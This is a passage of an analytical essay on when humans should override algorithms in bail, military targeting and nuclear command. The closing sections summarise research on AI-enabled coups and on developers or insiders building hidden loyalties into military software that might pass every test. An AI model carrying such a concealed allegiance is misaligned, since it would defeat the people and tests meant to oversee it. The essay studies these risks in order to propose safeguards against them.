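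Santoro objects to overrides by someone "with no more information than the system itself possesses", and his argument is persuasive under that condition. But the weapon operator in the warehouse case can see a queue that the software has no data on. Engineers can add a cue to a model only if something records it and delivers it in time.

### Bail judges who depart from the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether overrides improved decisions across 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the eastern United States. By law, the 62 judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence before trial. A simple points system scored that risk from factors such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of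 the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if free. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so the researchers could use the most lenient judges' cases to estimate how the people whom stricter judges detained would have behaved. They then calculated, for each judge,

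Δ*M* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm)

where *M* is the share of released defendants who miss court or get arrested again, and the algorithm releases as many people as the judge does. Without that last condition, a judge who was merely more lenient would look like a worse predictor.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the algorithm. Because the city released 83% of defendants, that meant about 20 more cases of misconduct for every 1,000 defendants. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

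The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information outside the score. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also reacted to irrelevant events. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points after they heard an unrelated case in which police had arrested someone for a serious violent crime while that person was on pretrial release. An operator shaken by the last strike might react similarly.

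It would be hard to give a veto only to people like the best 10%, because the researchers could estimate how many good judges there were but could not reliably identify them. The good judges did not differ from the rest in experience or politics, although they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The study is weaker evidence about subordinates. Bail judges are overseers, and those in the study usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything that was not in the file. Their record is stronger evidence against relying on a commander's hunches than against relying on an operator's report of what he can see.

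A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, points the other way. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 bail hearings in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Judges' decisions differed from its recommendation in roughly 30% of cases when they had not seen it and 25% when they had. Seeing it did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judges, largely because it would have demanded cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it.

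The two results conflict less than they appear to. The Dane County algorithm was harsher than the judges, so some of its mistakes may come from where its designers drew the line between cash bail and release rather than from ranking people poorly by risk. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference in harshness by holding the release rate constant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this literature and found that judges often override algorithms, but they found little evidence on when doing so helps.

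Whether judges override an algorithm also depends on what they stand to lose. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that advice to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because it shielded judges from blame if the defendant reoffended. Soldiers given a veto are likely to use it partly according to who will be blamed.

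### When people and AI do better together

Bail is one kind of decision, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 on many kinds of task. They measured each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

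| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where AI did better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people did better alone | +0.46 |

AI usually helped people, but where it outperformed them, letting them make the final decision usually lost some of its advantage.

In one experiment in the collection, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People got 55% of the reviews right alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. They got 81% of the birds right alone and 90% with the AI. If their errors were independent of the AI's, both would be wrong on only about 12% of the reviews (0.45 × 0.27), so someone who always knew which of them to believe could have scored 88%. People who are bad at a task are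 apparently also bad at judging when to overrule the AI.

The pattern has held for newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed a comparison with AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

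These averages do not settle whether an operator should have a veto. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision, whereas an operator with a veto could only block the system's decision. The experiments also measure accuracy, which would treat a needless pause and the death of a child as equal errors. Software may also be better than a soldier at recognising a rocket launcher but worse at noticing that a charity has moved into a building.

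That last possibility suggests dividing the work. *AutoAnalysis* found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the earlier analysis had just three experiments that divided tasks this way. But the finding fits the warehouse case, where the operator could check for civilians at the door and leave the rest to others.

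### What people on the spot know

The best evidence that junior staff can catch errors their superiors miss comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide which reports to investigate with the help of a risk score displayed by software. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers did not catch every error, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could sometimes tell that a score made no sense. A supervisor who saw only the score would have had no reason to doubt it.

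The evidence from parole is more ambiguous. Assamidanov and Powell (*Striking a Balance*, 2023) studied officers in Georgia who could supervise people more or less strictly than an algorithm advised. In 8,352 cases near the algorithm's cut-offs, officers chose stricter supervision 1,254 times and looser supervision 941 times. The stricter choices reduced reoffending, and the looser ones had no significant effect. The officers may have known which parolees needed watching, or closer supervision might reduce reoffending by anyone, in which case officers could have picked people at random and got the same result. The looser choices are more interesting because they freed officers' time without measurably increasing reoffending.

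Soldiers can also refuse to take part in unlawful violence, and the law sometimes requires them to. Refusal matters most when the commander is the problem, because no information from subordinates will change his mind.

### Anyone may halt, only the commander may launch

One compromise is to let anyone in the chain halt a strike but only the commander order one. The commander can correct a mistaken halt by ordering the strike later, but can't undo a mistaken strike. The rule also limits sabotage, because a disloyal analyst could delay an attack but not start one.

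Other workplaces have similar rules. On US Army firing ranges, anyone who sees something dangerous can call a ceasefire. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who spots a fault can pull a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if the leader hasn't resolved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work station.

The cord works well because someone has to come and look. In a targeting chain, the main difficulty is deciding who can restart the strike. If only the person who halted it can do so, he has a veto over his commander. If the commander can restart it without reading the objection, he can easily disregard the halt. A sensible rule would hold the strike until the commander has read the reason, and then let him proceed under his own name. That keeps one accountable person in charge, with the objection on record.

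Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on how much harm the delay could cause. Suppose the operator in the warehouse case thinks there is a 30% chance that the strike is a mistake. A mistaken strike might kill 50 people, which is 15 deaths on average (0.3 × 50). If the rockets are real, there may be a 2% chance that somebody fires them during a ten-minute hold and kills ten people, which is 0.14 deaths on average (0.7 × 0.02 × 10), so the hold is clearly right.

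A Patriot crew member might see a 30% chance that an apparent incoming missile is a friendly aircraft with two people aboard. Firing would cause 0.6 deaths on average (0.3 × 2). If a real missile has an even chance of hitting a barracks and killing 20 people, holding fire would cause 7 (0.7 × 0.5 × 20). He should let the battery fire, even though he has as much doubt as the weapon operator.

Letting subordinates stop an interceptor is dangerous because a mistaken halt could let a missile land. In February 1991, an Iraqi Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error in Patriot's software kept the battery from tracking it. Nobody had called a halt, but a mistaken one would have had the same effect.

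Crews could instead use a power to halt the system earlier. Before the Tornado shootdown in 2003, a junior soldier might have noticed that the battery was missing one of its identification codes. If he could have kept the battery out of automatic mode until someone loaded the code, he would have had hours to make his case instead of seconds. But a battery protects people less well while it is out of automatic mode.

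Many strikes fall between these extremes. A mobile launcher may escape during a ten-minute hold, and aircraft circling while the staff argue are exposed to enemy fire. A force could set the length of the hold by type of target, with no hold for incoming missiles and a long one for buildings that have been on a target list for years, as was the case at Minab.

### Petrov, Hering and the launch crews

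Nuclear weapons are the hardest case because a mistaken launch could kill millions of people, while a mistaken delay could let an attack destroy the weapons meant for retaliation.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the computer reported a handful of American missiles (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Petrov had learned to expect an all-out attack, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system.

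Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. According to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), he did not send the warning to his superiors, although protocol required it. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, and that Petrov judged it false in under five minutes. Both can be true if he withheld his own confirmation of the automatic alert. In either version, he could decide what to report but could neither launch a missile nor stop one.

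Petrov called his judgment "a funny feeling in my gut", but it was reasonable. If the chance of a real attack that night was 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000, an alarm alone would make an attack about 9% likely. If only one real attack in 20 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually look like that, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The software counted the missiles, but Petrov understood that such a small number made a real attack less likely.

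Petrov may not have saved the world, though people often say he did. The Soviet Union had built its forces to survive an attack and then retaliate, so its leaders might have waited even if he had confirmed the warning.

American launch crews have less discretion. They check that an order is authentic, meaning that its codes match, and then two officers turn their keys together. In 1973, while training for this job, Major Harold Hering learned that each launch officer controlled more firepower than all the generals in history (Radiolab, 2017). According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*, he asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president".

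The Air Force told him he had no need to know. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), it removed him from the course, and he had to leave the service after two years of appeals. He became a long-distance truck driver. He had only asked how he could tell whether an order was lawful, and had not refused one. His doubts may not have been unusual. The record in a later officer's case before the U.S. Claims Court (1989) included testimony that concerns about using nuclear weapons were common among people in missile training.

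The Air Force had a serious reason to refuse, even if it treated Hering badly. Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that crews will fire. A crew underground has minutes to act and can't find out what the president knows, let alone examine his state of mind. A single refusal would probably not stop a valid order, since other crews can launch the same missiles.

Subordinates who act on their own can also be dangerous. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, told Slate's writer that he had worked out how to launch all the missiles in his charge without authorisation. This is a good reason to stop crews from launching on their own, but not to stop them from halting a launch. In the Minuteman system, crews in other launch centres could already block a command from a single rogue centre, though not one from a president.

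A check on the president makes more sense higher up the chain of command. Slate reports that James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's defense secretary, was said to have asked commanders to check any unusual orders from Nixon with him first. In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a formal check for the first use of nuclear weapons, when no enemy missiles are on their way. The defense secretary would confirm that the order was valid, and the attorney general that it was legal. Delay does relatively little harm in that situation, and these officials could find out things that a launch crew can't.

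In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Keating links the idea to Petrov's example, but the agreement would not protect someone in Petrov's position. A president could comply with it while deciding alone, based on a software-generated warning that nobody has checked. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further by calling for a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. That covers the officer who assesses the warning and the crew that turns the keys, though it gives neither a right to refuse.

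### Replacing the people who could refuse

Hering asked what a subordinate should do if the person at the top is unfit to give orders. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), considers what happens if AI systems replace the subordinates. Even dictators have needed soldiers to use force and officials to run the state, and these people can refuse. Once AI systems can do their jobs, a leader whose systems obey him rather than the law can seize power without persuading anyone to help. The paper also warns that a developer or an insider could build hidden loyalties into military software long before using them.

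Soldiers' reluctance to carry out orders mattered recently in South Korea. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the parliament. Many of them moved slowly and avoided force, and within hours legislators got inside and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote partly to the troops' reluctance.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose it needs 50 officers and officials, and each has a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, all 50 will comply only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). If obedient software replaces 45 of them, the remaining five will all comply about 59% of the time. So AI could weaken this safeguard long before it replaces a whole army.

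Human refusal is a less reliable check than it would be if people decided independently. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese army sent him to prison, and his unit went without him. Soldiers carried out most of the 457 coup attempts that Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) counted between 1950 and 2010, and about half of the attempts succeeded. Soldiers can also undermine a lawful government by refusing to defend it.

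Davidson and colleagues propose that developers and governments write rules forbidding AI systems from helping anyone seize power, and that outside experts test the systems for hidden loyalties. They also propose that governments spread control over military AI so that no one person commands most of it. These measures support one another, since a rule against coups offers no protection if a hidden instruction can cancel it.

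The rule amounts to giving software the right to refuse, and the objections to a human veto apply to it too. Someone has to decide which orders are unlawful, and courts can take months to do that. An enemy might trick a defensive system into treating a lawful order as a coup. The rule would also be hard to reconcile with the US memorandum of June 2026, which calls for military AI to respect the chain of command. Limiting refusal to flagrant cases, such as an order to surround a parliament, would reduce these problems. Software has the advantage that testers can run it through thousands of hypothetical orders beforehand, which nobody can do with a human officer. However, a system with a well-hidden loyalty might pass every test.

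Keeping people in the jobs where refusal matters most would be simpler. The main objection is that rivals who automate will fight faster. Keating reports that the Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, so the pressure to automate already exists. But speed matters much less when an army deploys against its own citizens than when it shoots down missiles. A country could automate its air defences and still require human soldiers, under several separate commanders, for any armed operation at home.
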